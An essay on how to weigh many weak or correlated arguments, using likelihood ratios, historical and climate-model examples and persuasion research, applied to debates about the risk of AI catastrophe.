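Suppose a claim has a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and there are twelve arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who hears only one of them should move from 1% to about 1.5%. But if the twelve are conditionally independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Since 1.5¹² is about 130, the odds rise to about 130 to 99, or 1.31, and the probability rises to about 57%. The twelve arguments together are therefore P-inductive, although none of them comes close to being so alone.

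The result depends heavily on how strong each argument is. With a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the twelve arguments would raise the probability to only 3%, and with a ratio of 2, to 98%. Hardly anyone can tell a ratio of 1.1 from one of 1.5 by feel, and a reader who is slightly too generous to one argument will probably be slightly too generous to the others. If the ratio is 1.5 but there are also six independent arguments against the claim, each as strong as one of the twelve for it, they cancel six of the twelve and the probability is about 10%.

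If each argument has a ratio of 1, the result is 1% however many arguments there are, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. Repeating such an argument in different words or in a more prestigious journal doesn't change the result.

There is an exception, which fits Peirce's phrase about connected fibres: facts that give no support separately can give support together. Suppose detectives learn that a killer was left-handed. If they know nothing about Smith's hands, this has a ratio of 1 for his guilt. Learning only that Smith is left-handed would also have a ratio of 1. Together, the two facts count against him. If 10% of people are left-handed, a match is certain if Smith did it and has a 10% chance if somebody else did, so the combined ratio is 10. But these facts are two premises of a single argument. Twelve complete, unrelated arguments that each give no support still give none when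 combined.

### The effect of overlap

The 57% depends on independence. To see how much, think of each argument as a reading on an instrument. The reading tends to be higher if the claim is true, but it also contains a random error that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The correlation r measures how far the errors in two readings go up and down together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If every pair among n readings has the same correlation, the whole set is worth only as much as this number of independent readings:

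n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twelve arguments with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent arguments. Their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 raised to that power, or about 2.1, which raises the probability from 1% to about 2%. If all twelve were independent, they would make the claim more likely than not.

| Correlation between arguments | Independent arguments they are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability, from a prior of 1% |
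| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | 130 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 10.8 | 80 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which few people would notice, lowers the probability from 57% to 9%. Adding more arguments of the same kind does not help much. If the correlation is r, any number of arguments is worth at most 1 ÷ r independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.5, a thousand arguments are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

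These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation whether the claim is true or false. They also assume that every pair of arguments overlaps equally and that each argument alone has a ratio of exactly 1.5. Real arguments aren't instrument readings, and nobody has measured the correlation between, say, two arguments about how AI systems acquire goals. We can't use the formula to decide what to believe about AI, but it does show how quickly overlap can reduce the benefit of having many arguments. If Logan Zoellner's combined ratio of 2 for the weak arguments about AI covered twelve arguments of this strength, the formula would give a correlation a little above 0.5.

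### What makes arguments independent

Arguments can be conditionally independent even though they all support the same conclusion. For example, closed curtains and uncollected post both suggest that a neighbour is away, and it does no harm if they occur together only for that reason. The problem arises when something else, such as an illness, could cause both while the neighbour is at home.

Swinburne (1991), in *The Justification of Theism*, gives an example of weak arguments adding up. John's fingerprints are on a burgled safe, a witness saw him nearby at the time of the burglary, and a lot of money is hidden in his house. He may still be innocent. Perhaps Brown planted the fingerprints, Smith dressed up as John, and Robinson hid the money, without any of them knowing about the others. Swinburne thinks the evidence doesn't support this story, because it needs three people acting separately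 to explain what John's guilt would explain by itself.

The clues count against John's innocence because, if he is innocent, several coincidences must have occurred. Suppose all three clues are certain to appear if he is guilty, and each has a 10% chance of appearing for some unrelated reason if he is innocent. Together, the clues are then 1,000 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Now suppose that, if he is innocent, there is a 1% chance that an enemy planted all three. The chance of seeing the three clues if he is innocent rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91. Seven more clues of the same kind would have multiplied the original ratio by ten million, but if the enemy could have planted those too, the ratio can never exceed 100. A single unlikely common cause can therefore limit how strongly any number of clues supports a conclusion.

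Arguments can have a common cause of error in several ways, the simplest of which is a shared premise. Sharing a premise does little harm if it is nearly certain, as when several arguments all rely on arithmetic. A doubtful shared premise does more harm, even if nobody states it. Graham Oppy (2006), in *Graham Oppy on the Cumulative Case for God*, makes a related point about deductive arguments. Anyone can combine several valid arguments for God into one that needs only one of the original sets of premises to be true, but Oppy warns that the combined argument isn't guaranteed to be better than the originals. One reason is that if every set includes the same doubtful premise, they all fail if that premise is false.

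Arguments can also share a method or come from the same people. A dozen surveys that use the same misleading question will get the same misleading answer, however many people they reach. If four researchers carried out nearly all the studies that support a claim, their habits and mistakes may affect every study, even if each tests the claim in a different way. A reader who knows little about nutrition and finishes a book in favour of low-carbohydrate diets will have plenty of arguments for such diets, but one author will have chosen them all, even if they share no premise.

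The best evidence that arguments are independent is that they would have to go wrong for different reasons. Counting authors, papers or topics is only a rough substitute.

### Perrin's molecules

The French physicist Jean Perrin assembled a very strong collection of arguments for the existence of atoms and molecules, which some scientists still doubted around 1900. In *Les Atomes* (1913), he listed thirteen ways of working out Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance, such as about 2 grams of hydrogen gas.

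One of his own methods used tiny grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, in water. He counted the grains under a microscope at different heights and found that they thinned out towards the top, as the atmosphere does. He could calculate Avogadro's number from how quickly they thinned out with height and how heavy each grain was. Another method used how far such grains wander as molecules knock them about. Others used the viscosity of gases, the blueness of the sky (which depends on how molecules scatter sunlight), the light from hot bodies, and the rate at which radium produces helium. The answers all lay between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Most were somewhat higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, but they agreed closely with one another.

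A mistake in counting grains of resin wouldn't affect an estimate based on the colour of the sky, so it is hard to think of an error that could have pushed all the methods towards the same number. The thirteen arguments aren't fully independent, because four of them concern grains moving in a liquid and use much of the same theory, and another four concern radioactivity. Suppose that they amount to only six, and that if there were no molecules, each calculation would be equally likely to give an answer in any of ten successive powers of ten. Then the other five would all fall in the same power of ten as the first by luck only once in 100,000 times. The ten is invented, but any plausible figure would make luck a poor explanation.

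Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist who had long opposed atoms, accepted them around 1909, partly because of the work on moving grains. Some philosophers still dispute what the agreement proved. Bas van Fraassen argues that each calculation assumed that molecules exist, and that Perrin's achievement was to tie the theory firmly to measurement. His argument matters for whether scientists should believe in things they can't see, but even on his view, the agreement was a test the theory could easily have failed.

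Arguments for an AI catastrophe agree only on a yes-or-no answer, which many unrelated mistakes could produce, whereas Perrin's methods agreed on a number that each could easily have missed. When people who worry about AI estimate the risk, their figures range from a few per cent to near certainty.

### Climate models

Agreement among climate models is hard to judge. Research groups have built dozens of these models, and on some questions nearly all of them produce similar results. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked whether agreement among the models of the time on an interesting claim about future climate makes the claim likely to be true, whether it should at least raise scientists' confidence significantly, and whether it makes their evidence for the claim more secure. She concluded that the usual arguments don't establish any of these.

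Scientists mostly use whatever climate models research groups happen to have built, and nobody chose those models to cover the range of reasonable possibilities. The groups read the same papers, borrow code and simplify some of the same processes, such as the behaviour of clouds too small for the models to represent. If a shared simplification is wrong, many models may be wrong in the same direction. Long-range predictions also can't be checked in time to find out how often the models are right when they agree.

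In 2011, the climate scientists Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler tried to measure the overlap among 24 climate models by comparing their errors in simulating recent climate. They estimated that the set was worth only about eight independent models, which is still a good deal better than one. In the formula for equally correlated readings, a correlation of just 0.09 would produce the same reduction.

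None of this is a reason to doubt that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because that conclusion also rests on laboratory measurements of how gases absorb heat, temperature records and evidence about past climates, which would have to be wrong for separate reasons. Parker's doubts apply most to claims that only the models support, such as a detailed forecast of rainfall in one region. Forecasts of AI takeover seem closer to those claims, and they don't have models that anyone has compared with decades of observations.

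### When variety confirms less

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that varied evidence isn't always better than more evidence of the same kind. They imagined instruments that may be reliable, in which case they always give the right answer, or unreliable, in which case they answer at random.

Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 10% of the time whether or not the claim being tested is true. A scientist can get two positive results from the same instrument or one from each of two independent instruments. With one instrument, the chance of two positives is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.208, if the claim is true. If it is false, only an unreliable instrument could give two positives, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.008. The likelihood ratio is 26. With two instruments, each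 positive has a probability of 0.28 if the claim is true and 0.08 if it is false, a ratio of 3.5. Together they give 3.5², or about 12, so the less varied evidence is more than twice as strong.

This is because a second yes from the same instrument is also good evidence that the instrument is reliable. An instrument that answers at random and seldom gives a yes is very unlikely to give two in a row. With two instruments, each gives only one yes, which is weaker evidence that it is reliable. If unreliable instruments gave a yes half the time, two yeses from the same instrument would be much weaker evidence of its reliability. The ratios would then be 2 for one instrument and 2.25 for two, so using two instruments would give slightly stronger evidence than using one.

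The result also depends on unreliable instruments giving a fresh random answer each time. Many real instruments are consistently biased, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. In 2013, François Claveau reworked the model so that unreliable sources were systematically biased, and found that two fully independent sources are then better than one source used twice. With the same figures, if an unreliable instrument always repeats its first answer, a second yes from the same instrument leaves the ratio at 3.5, compared with about 12 for two instruments. But Claveau also found that when sources are only partly independent, a little more independence doesn't always strengthen confirmation.

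People who argue about AI are usually more like a biased scale, which errs in the same direction each time, than an instrument whose errors are random. Someone who has long been convinced that catastrophe is coming, or that it isn't, will probably offer another argument for that view whether or not it is true, so their tenth argument adds little to the first nine. An argument from someone who uses different methods and had expected to reach the opposite conclusion is usually stronger evidence.

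## How people judge a set of arguments

In conversation, a weak argument for a claim often seems not to make listeners more confident in it, though even a little support should make them slightly more confident. The forum post *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* describes how its writer used to explain why advanced AI might arrive soon by listing reasons, the most important first. The listener would challenge a doubtful reason further down the list and, if the writer couldn't defend it, reject the whole set. The writer suspected that the two best reasons alone would have been more persuasive. The post quotes an explanation from someone called Ronny, who thinks that people average the quality of the arguments they hear when they should add them up.

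### Adding and averaging

In *The paradox of argument strength* (2024), Obermaier and Koch tested this in four experiments in Germany. Participants read a made-up article or post in favour of an unfamiliar proposal, such as rerouting a railway line. Some read one strong argument, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. They then rated the proposal from 1 to 5 on scales such as bad to good. The last column of the table gives the change in ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

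| Proposal | Participants | Strength of the extra arguments (1 to 5) | Support with strong argument alone | Support with extra arguments | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural centre | 153 | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| Railway | 172 | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| Swimming pool | 118 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| Health check | 123 | 1.5 to 1.8 | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
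| Health check (same experiment) | 123 | 3.2 to 3.5 | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.55 |

Adding moderate arguments to a strong one increased support, but adding weak ones reduced it. In the health-check experiment, the strong argument was that a yearly examination can catch heart disease early. Support rose when the post also mentioned diet tips, a check for emotional stress and savings for the health system. It fell when the post instead added a free video about cholesterol, a glimpse of hospital life and a break from routine.

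"Averaging" only roughly describes the drops. In the railway experiment, another group read only the three weak arguments and rated the project 2.70. If all four arguments had counted equally, the group that read all of them would have rated it about 3. That group rated it 3.47, so the strong argument counted for nearly three times as much as the three weak ones together.

The drops are also modest, and each comes from comparing two groups of about 40 to 60 people. The drop in the railway experiment would not be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, although the other two would. The weak arguments always came first, and participants had little at stake. The swimming-pool result may not be a mistake, because the article put the cost at 240,000 euros and people learned that some of that money would go on scratched tiles, which is a fact about the project itself. But a weak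 argument for a factual claim, such as a forecast, doesn't usually change the claim itself.

### Three arguments or nine

How people respond to a long list of arguments also depends on how much they have at stake. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read an editorial in favour of a new campus policy. They varied the number of arguments (three or nine), the strength of the arguments, and whether the policy was likely to affect the students. According to *15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023), students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with more at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three if they were strong, but less persuasive if they were weak.

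Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, explain the first result by a rule of thumb. In most people's experience, good cases tend to be longer, so someone who isn't reading closely may treat length as a sign of strength. Such a reader errs in the opposite direction from one who averages, giving credit for nine arguments even if the last six repeat the first three.

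The second result is less surprising given how Petty and Cacioppo chose their weak arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that they defined a weak message as one that produces mostly unfavourable thoughts when people think about it. Nine arguments of that kind should reduce agreement more than three would, so the result is little evidence about arguments that give a conclusion slight but real support.

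Other experiments don't fit the pattern neatly. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments changed opinions more than two only among people who expected to discuss the topic later. The other participants were influenced by how likeable the speaker was instead. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later comparison of nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality, in which the number had no significant overall effect.

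### Irrelevant facts and weak evidence

Irrelevant facts can also weaken the effect of relevant ones on people's judgments. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley called this the dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours a week he studied. People predicted very different grades for 3 hours and for 31, but their predictions moved towards the average when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept.

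Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the task with 160 undergraduates. Those told only how many hours a student studied predicted grades that differed by 0.58 points from the average of 3.0. Others also read that the student was cheerful and sometimes played tennis, and their predictions differed from the average by only 0.32. Among undergraduates who expected to explain their predictions in an interview, the extra facts reduced the difference from 0.62 to 0.11. These undergraduates had tried harder to find a use for every fact. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and would therefore get poor grades.

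Each of those figures comes from only 20 students. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Stevenor, Shea and colleagues ran the grade task with 796 people, following a plan they had registered in advance, and did not reproduce the effect. Researchers have found dilution in other tasks, including judgements of witness testimony in *The dilution effect*, so it may well be real in some settings, but its size in the grade task is now in doubt.

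It is also unclear which of the two judgements is wrong. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants estimated likelihood ratios for simple visual evidence, so the researchers could check their answers. Participants judged the mixture of useful and useless evidence accurately but overrated the useful evidence when they saw it alone, apparently because they made assumptions about the features they couldn't see. Similarly, someone who hears a single excellent argument for an AI catastrophe may assume there are more like it, and a list that adds only weaker arguments would then correct that mistake.

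The weak evidence effect is more extreme than dilution, because a fact that supports a claim leaves people less confident in it than if they had heard nothing. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported the effect in 2011 after five experiments. In one question, people estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 (Brown University, 2011). Those who read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who didn't, although a separate group had rated the bill as evidence in favour. In two experiments, people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if a prediction came true. One prediction was that Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and fewer people bet on it after reading that a Republican in a close race had won an endorsement.

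Fernbach's explanation is that people "take what you suggest and run with it". They think about the tax credit, see that $250 won't sell many cars, and forget the other reasons why electric cars might spread. People who get no evidence think of those reasons for themselves. He told ABC News (2011) that the experiments tested quick, intuitive judgements, though he expected weak evidence to influence slower ones too.

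### Bad arguments as evidence about the speaker

A commenter on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about these experiments, thought the participants might have been right. Evidence usually comes from someone who chose to report it, so a listener should also consider why that person chose this piece. If a prosecutor with months to prepare calls only one witness, who saw very little, the jury may reasonably conclude that the prosecutor has no better evidence.

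Samuel Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this idea with a game in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021). (Samuel Barnett is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A judge has to decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more than five inches. A contestant, who can see the sticks and wins if the judge says yes, shows the judge one of them. A contestant who wanted to win would show the longest stick, so if the judge sees a six-inch stick, the others are probably no longer than that, even though six inches looks like mild support for yes.

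The difference can be large. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, a six-inch stick picked at random leaves about a 54% chance that the average length is above five inches. If the contestant picked the longest stick and it is six inches, the chance is about 3%.

Samuel Barnett and colleagues asked 723 people to predict which stick a contestant would show, and then to act as judge. Two-thirds expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, weak evidence moved this group to 34.7, against the side it was meant to help. The others stayed at 50.1. The researchers didn't assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that some people who lower their confidence after seeing weak evidence are reasoning about the speaker, and that if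 anything they don't lower it enough.

A bad argument can also show that the speaker has poor judgement. Suppose a listener hears a technical argument that she can't check, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the speaker is careful. A careful speaker would give such an argument 60% of the time if the conclusion were true and 10% if it were false, while a careless one would give it 60% of the time either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 3, which would raise her confidence in the conclusion from 50% to 75%.

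The speaker then adds a silly argument, which careless speakers do 60% of the time and careful ones 10%. That alone lowers the chance that the speaker is careful from 80% to 40%. The ratio for the technical argument falls to 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6), or 1.5, and she should end at 60%. She is less confident only because she trusts the speaker less, although an observer might say that she had averaged the two arguments.

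The silly argument would give her no reason to doubt the technical one if she could check the technical one herself, or if it came from a different speaker. So averaging makes the most sense for listeners who depend on a single speaker, and the least for people who can follow the arguments or have gathered them from many sources.

Giving many arguments can make people suspicious of a speaker, even if the arguments are good. Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala showed 374 people either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. The ten reviews made the reviewer seem more expert but also more biased, and people were no keener to try the restaurant. But most people expect a reviewer to post only one review of a restaurant, so ten reviews by one person are more unusual than ten arguments in a long essay.

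### Campaigns about AI risk

Ronny's main worry was about public campaigns. If people turn a complicated claim into a social movement, many more people will argue for it, and the average quality of their arguments will fall sharply. The public may then find the opponents more reasonable, even if the best arguments for the claim are very good, and especially if those arguments are hard to follow. Ronny was thinking of AI risk, and considered this a real drawback of building a popular movement but not a decisive objection to one.

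The comments on the post contain several other explanations. One commenter suggested that people add arguments up but stop listening once the total seems too implausible. Another thought that listeners attack the doubtful reason because they have something to say about it, and may privately have accepted the others. Ronny wondered whether people judge a speaker they dislike by the worst argument and one they like by the best. Another commenter pointed out that a movement's opponents draw attention to the most objectionable things its members say, which would give the public a poor impression of the movement without anyone averaging anything.

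The German experiments count against nitpicking as a complete explanation, because participants gave ratings and had nobody to argue with, but we can conclude little else from them. We would expect the railway group's 3.47 if every reader gave some weight to the weak arguments, but also if about a quarter of the readers gave up before reaching the strong argument and the rest ignored the weak ones. Telling these explanations apart would require studying how individual readers reacted and putting the strong argument first for some of them.

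Whichever explanation is right, it concerns what persuades people, and a campaign can become less persuasive without its conclusion becoming less likely. A foolish slogan on a placard may reflect the views of the person holding it, or how short organisers think a slogan must be, so it is poor evidence about what a specialist would say with an hour to explain. Logan Zoellner's complaint that most arguments for doom are bad or weak describes the typical argument, so it is of little help to a reader who can assess the best ones.

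Obermaier and Koch advise persuaders to use their strong and moderate arguments and leave out the feeble ones. This is sensible advice for a campaigner, but it makes the resulting case harder to judge. A reader who sees three good arguments doesn't know whether the writer had only those or left out twenty weaker ones. Someone who lists every argument may persuade fewer people but give them a more accurate picture.

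### Correcting for averaging

Readers can partly protect themselves by judging each argument separately. They could decide how far the best argument would move them on its own, then ask whether each of the others would have raised or lowered their confidence if they had heard it first. If an argument would have had no effect by itself but seems to lower their confidence when added to the others, the reason should be something about the speaker, and they can ask whether they were relying on that speaker at all.

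Trying to judge carefully may not prevent dilution. Meyvis (2002) notes that information can dilute a judgement even when it is obviously irrelevant, and Tetlock and Boettger's students did worse when they expected to justify their answers. Changing the form of the question may help more. In Eilifsen and Messier's *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (2017), irrelevant evidence diluted auditors' estimates of fraud risk less when they answered in frequencies instead of probabilities. An auditor can picture a hundred similar companies and estimate how many are committing fraud, but it is much harder to picture a hundred civilisations that have built machines more capable than themselves. For AI, this method would therefore mostly help with smaller questions, such as how often trained systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

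## What the search for arguments reveals

In many university debating competitions, teams learn their topic and assigned side fifteen minutes before the debate. They nearly always arrive with four or five arguments. Someone who heard only one team and counted its arguments would learn almost nothing about the question, because the same team could have found about as many for the other side. Readers who judge each argument fairly and separately face a similar problem, because the number of arguments found depends heavily on who looked for them and for how long.

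### Finding what one looks for

Weak arguments are the easiest kind to produce on demand, since wanting a conclusion to be true doesn't make a proof of it rigorous. Weak arguments on the other side are also easy to ignore. Blum (2018) reports that the psychologist John Petrocelli found people cared less about evidence when they had to give an opinion than when they were free not to. They were more careful when they expected a knowledgeable reader. Petrocelli thinks people often assume that if they can come up with an argument, they have evidence.

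Suppose a woman gives a claim a 10% chance and then hears that an enthusiast went looking for weak arguments for it and found a dozen. If such a search would succeed 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, and she should raise her estimate to 11.7%. If she ignored the search and treated the arguments as twelve independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, she would reach 94%. She could learn more by reading the arguments than by counting them, but only if they are better or worse than what an enthusiast would find for a false claim.

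People usually suspect those who expect an AI catastrophe of motivated search. But Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, writes that readers have "every incentive to disbelieve" Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody wants to die, and many people like AI products or own shares in AI companies. Either motive makes the number of arguments less informative.

### Which arguments reach people

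Someone who spends their time with one side will hear many weak arguments for that side and few for the other, even if nobody is trying to mislead them. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes how its author read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, which historians reject, and found it so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Someone who mostly hears one side would do better to ignore the number of arguments and compare the strongest one they know on each side, after trying to improve the one from the side they hear less often.

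In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that selection affects both which arguments about AI risk people discover and which ones they pass on. In his view, a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community had put as much effort into arguments against it. If so, a newcomer would find the case for danger better developed even if equally good arguments could be found for both sides.

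*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* includes the sceptical point that AI risk makes a good setting for a story. This is a fair explanation of why people would repeat frightening arguments more often than arguments that progress will be gradual and manageable, but real dangers also make good stories.

The search for arguments was never entirely one-sided. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) set out the case for existential risk as she had heard it in many conversations with people in the field, then listed the gaps she saw in it. Sceptics, including the founders of Mechanize, have written a good deal more since then. But nobody has measured how much effort each side has put in, so nobody knows how much to correct for the difference.

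A single talk can change people's estimates of risk considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience's answers before and after a talk at Harvard that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impedes its development, rose from 50% to 70%. It rose less among people who already knew the subject, perhaps because they had already taken the same arguments into account, or because they also knew the replies. The initial median of 50% suggests that people who attend a talk about AI and extinction are not typical of the public.

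### Doubters who leave early

People who expect a catastrophe sometimes say that most of those who have seriously engaged with the arguments agree with them. An economist has explained how this could happen even if the case is poor. People hear a first round of arguments and decide whether to spend more time on the subject. How convincing the arguments seem depends partly on how good they are and partly on chance. Those who are unimpressed stop listening. The others explain their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening accept the forecast.

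Suppose 1,000 people start on a case with five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who get that far. Then 200 people leave at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on, until about 328 accept the whole case. They can truthfully say that 80% of the people who heard all five steps agree with them, and that each doubter's objection is unusual, since four out of five people who considered the step the doubter rejected accepted it. But about two-thirds of the people who started have rejected the case. The doubters left at different steps, so they never put their objections together, and only believers remain to judge the case as a whole.

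This would happen whether the case was true or false. Mathematics courses also lose students at every stage, and the few who finish are right about the theorems. In a difficult field, one person or a small group may understand something years before anyone else, as Einstein did with general relativity. Outsiders can't easily tell such a group from one that has merely lost its doubters. So high agreement among people who know the arguments is poor evidence for the conclusion, but it isn't evidence against it.

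A bad early step may even protect the later ones from criticism. Fraudsters who write to strangers about a fortune in Nigeria seem to benefit from telling an implausible story, because wary people delete the message and only those likely to pay reply. Similarly, if a movement has an off-putting first argument or an abrasive leader, few of its critics may ever read its later arguments, even if nobody planned it that way. Its members could then sincerely report that hardly anyone has refuted those arguments.

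*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a pattern that this process could explain. Only 15% of the experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. The survey's author suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But experts who found the first arguments unconvincing would also have had little reason to read further and learn its vocabulary.

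To separate these explanations, researchers have to assign people to hear the arguments rather than let them choose. The survey did this on a small scale by giving each participant one of four short readings at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. This is only weak evidence against unfamiliarity being the main cause, because nobody can learn a field in five minutes. Even in this test, 24 of the 111 participants left before the last part of the survey.

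A more demanding test is to have committed doubters discuss the question with believers. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 0.12%. So some people do hear the arguments to the end and remain very sceptical. But the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show what proportion of people would be persuaded if everyone had to do the same.

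### Counting both sides

The mathematician who recommended combining many weak arguments later answered critics who worried about selection. He meant that people should list weak arguments on both sides before comparing them, not that they could choose a position, think of a dozen reasons for it and conclude that it was true. If the question is important, he added, they should also ask people who hold the opposite view for their arguments. He thought even slight arguments belonged on the list. One of his examples was that Roger Penrose is a great physicist, which is a small reason to take his views about consciousness seriously, even for people who think they are wrong.

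His example looked one-sided because he gave six arguments that a quantitative degree raises earnings and none that it lowers them. He replied that he had started with only low confidence in the claim and would have welcomed arguments against it, but that nobody had offered any beyond objections to his six. He would have expected to come across more and better arguments against the claim if it were false. One critic still thought that whether someone finds a weak argument must depend more on what they believe than on what is true.

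The critic is probably right about a single search, so it helps to compare two. Suppose two equally keen teams look for arguments on opposite sides, and each finds twelve on average if its side is true and ten if it is false. If arguments turn up independently of one another, each extra argument on one side multiplies the odds in its favour by 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. A result of twelve to ten therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.2², or 1.44, and a result of twelve to four has a ratio of 1.2⁸, or about 4.3. Only the difference between the two totals affects the ratio. But this method works only if the teams are equally keen, and nobody knows whether they are in the AI dispute.

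### When nobody finds a strong argument

A single bad argument is no evidence against its conclusion, but a long search that finds only bad or weak ones might be. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in a collection of essays that came out in 1971 after his death, wrote that he had not seen a good argument for the existence of God, and that this was a good argument against it. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, proved that this kind of inference can be valid. Their proof assumes that:

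- The person is unsure how many good arguments for the claim exist.
- The more good arguments exist, the more likely the claim is to be true.
- The more good arguments exist, the less likely a search is to miss them all.
- Once the number of good arguments is fixed, whether anyone has found one says nothing further about the claim.

If these conditions hold, finding no good argument must make the claim less probable. The proof doesn't establish by how much, and the reduction may be tiny.

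How much the failure to find a strong argument counts against a claim depends on how surprising that failure would be if the claim were true. Suppose the woman who started at 10% searches and finds a dozen weak arguments, with the same chances as before, but no strong one. The probability of finding no strong argument is 0.60 if the claim is true and 0.98 if it is false. The last two rows of the table use 0.90 instead of 0.60, on the assumption that strong evidence would be scarce even if the claim were true.

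| Result of the search | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dozen weak arguments | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 11.7% |
| No strong argument | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 6.4% |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.784 | 0.73 | 7.5% |
| No strong argument, if strong evidence is scarce | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 9.3% |
| Both, if strong evidence is scarce | 0.855 | 0.784 | 1.09 | 10.8% |

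With the first set of figures, the failure to find a strong argument hurts the claim more than the dozen arguments help it, and she ends up giving the claim a probability of about 7.5%. With the second set, she gives it about 10.8%. The search as a whole counts against the claim if the chance of finding no strong argument for a true claim is below about 0.83.

The rows marked "both" treat the two results as independent, which may be wrong, because someone who finds a strong argument might stop looking for weak ones. This hardly matters in the example, because the first answer must lie between 7.1% and 7.9%, and the second between 10.6% and 11.4%, regardless of how the two results are related.

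*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* explains the effect of scarcity using the example of a suspect who hasn't confessed. Suppose a confession is 20 times as likely from a guilty suspect as from an innocent one. If 40% of guilty suspects confess, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, in favour of innocence. If only 1% confess, the ratio is about 1.01, so silence is almost no evidence of innocence, even though a confession would be just as strong evidence of guilt as before.

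How much a set of arguments supports a claim also depends on how hard people searched for them. A chat reproduced in *Biased information as anti-information* (2012) includes a calculation about a clever advocate. The quality of arguments follows a bell curve, with an average of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The advocate presents his four best arguments, which score from 1.07 to 1.10, all above both averages. If they were the only four he had, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.3 in favor of the claim. If he chose them from six, the ratio is 1.29. If he chose them from ten, it is 0.40, and the same four arguments count against the claim, because an advocate with ten arguments for something true would usually have better ones to show. People who expect an AI catastrophe have been collecting arguments for more than twenty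 years, so their best ones should be quite good whether or not the conclusion is true.

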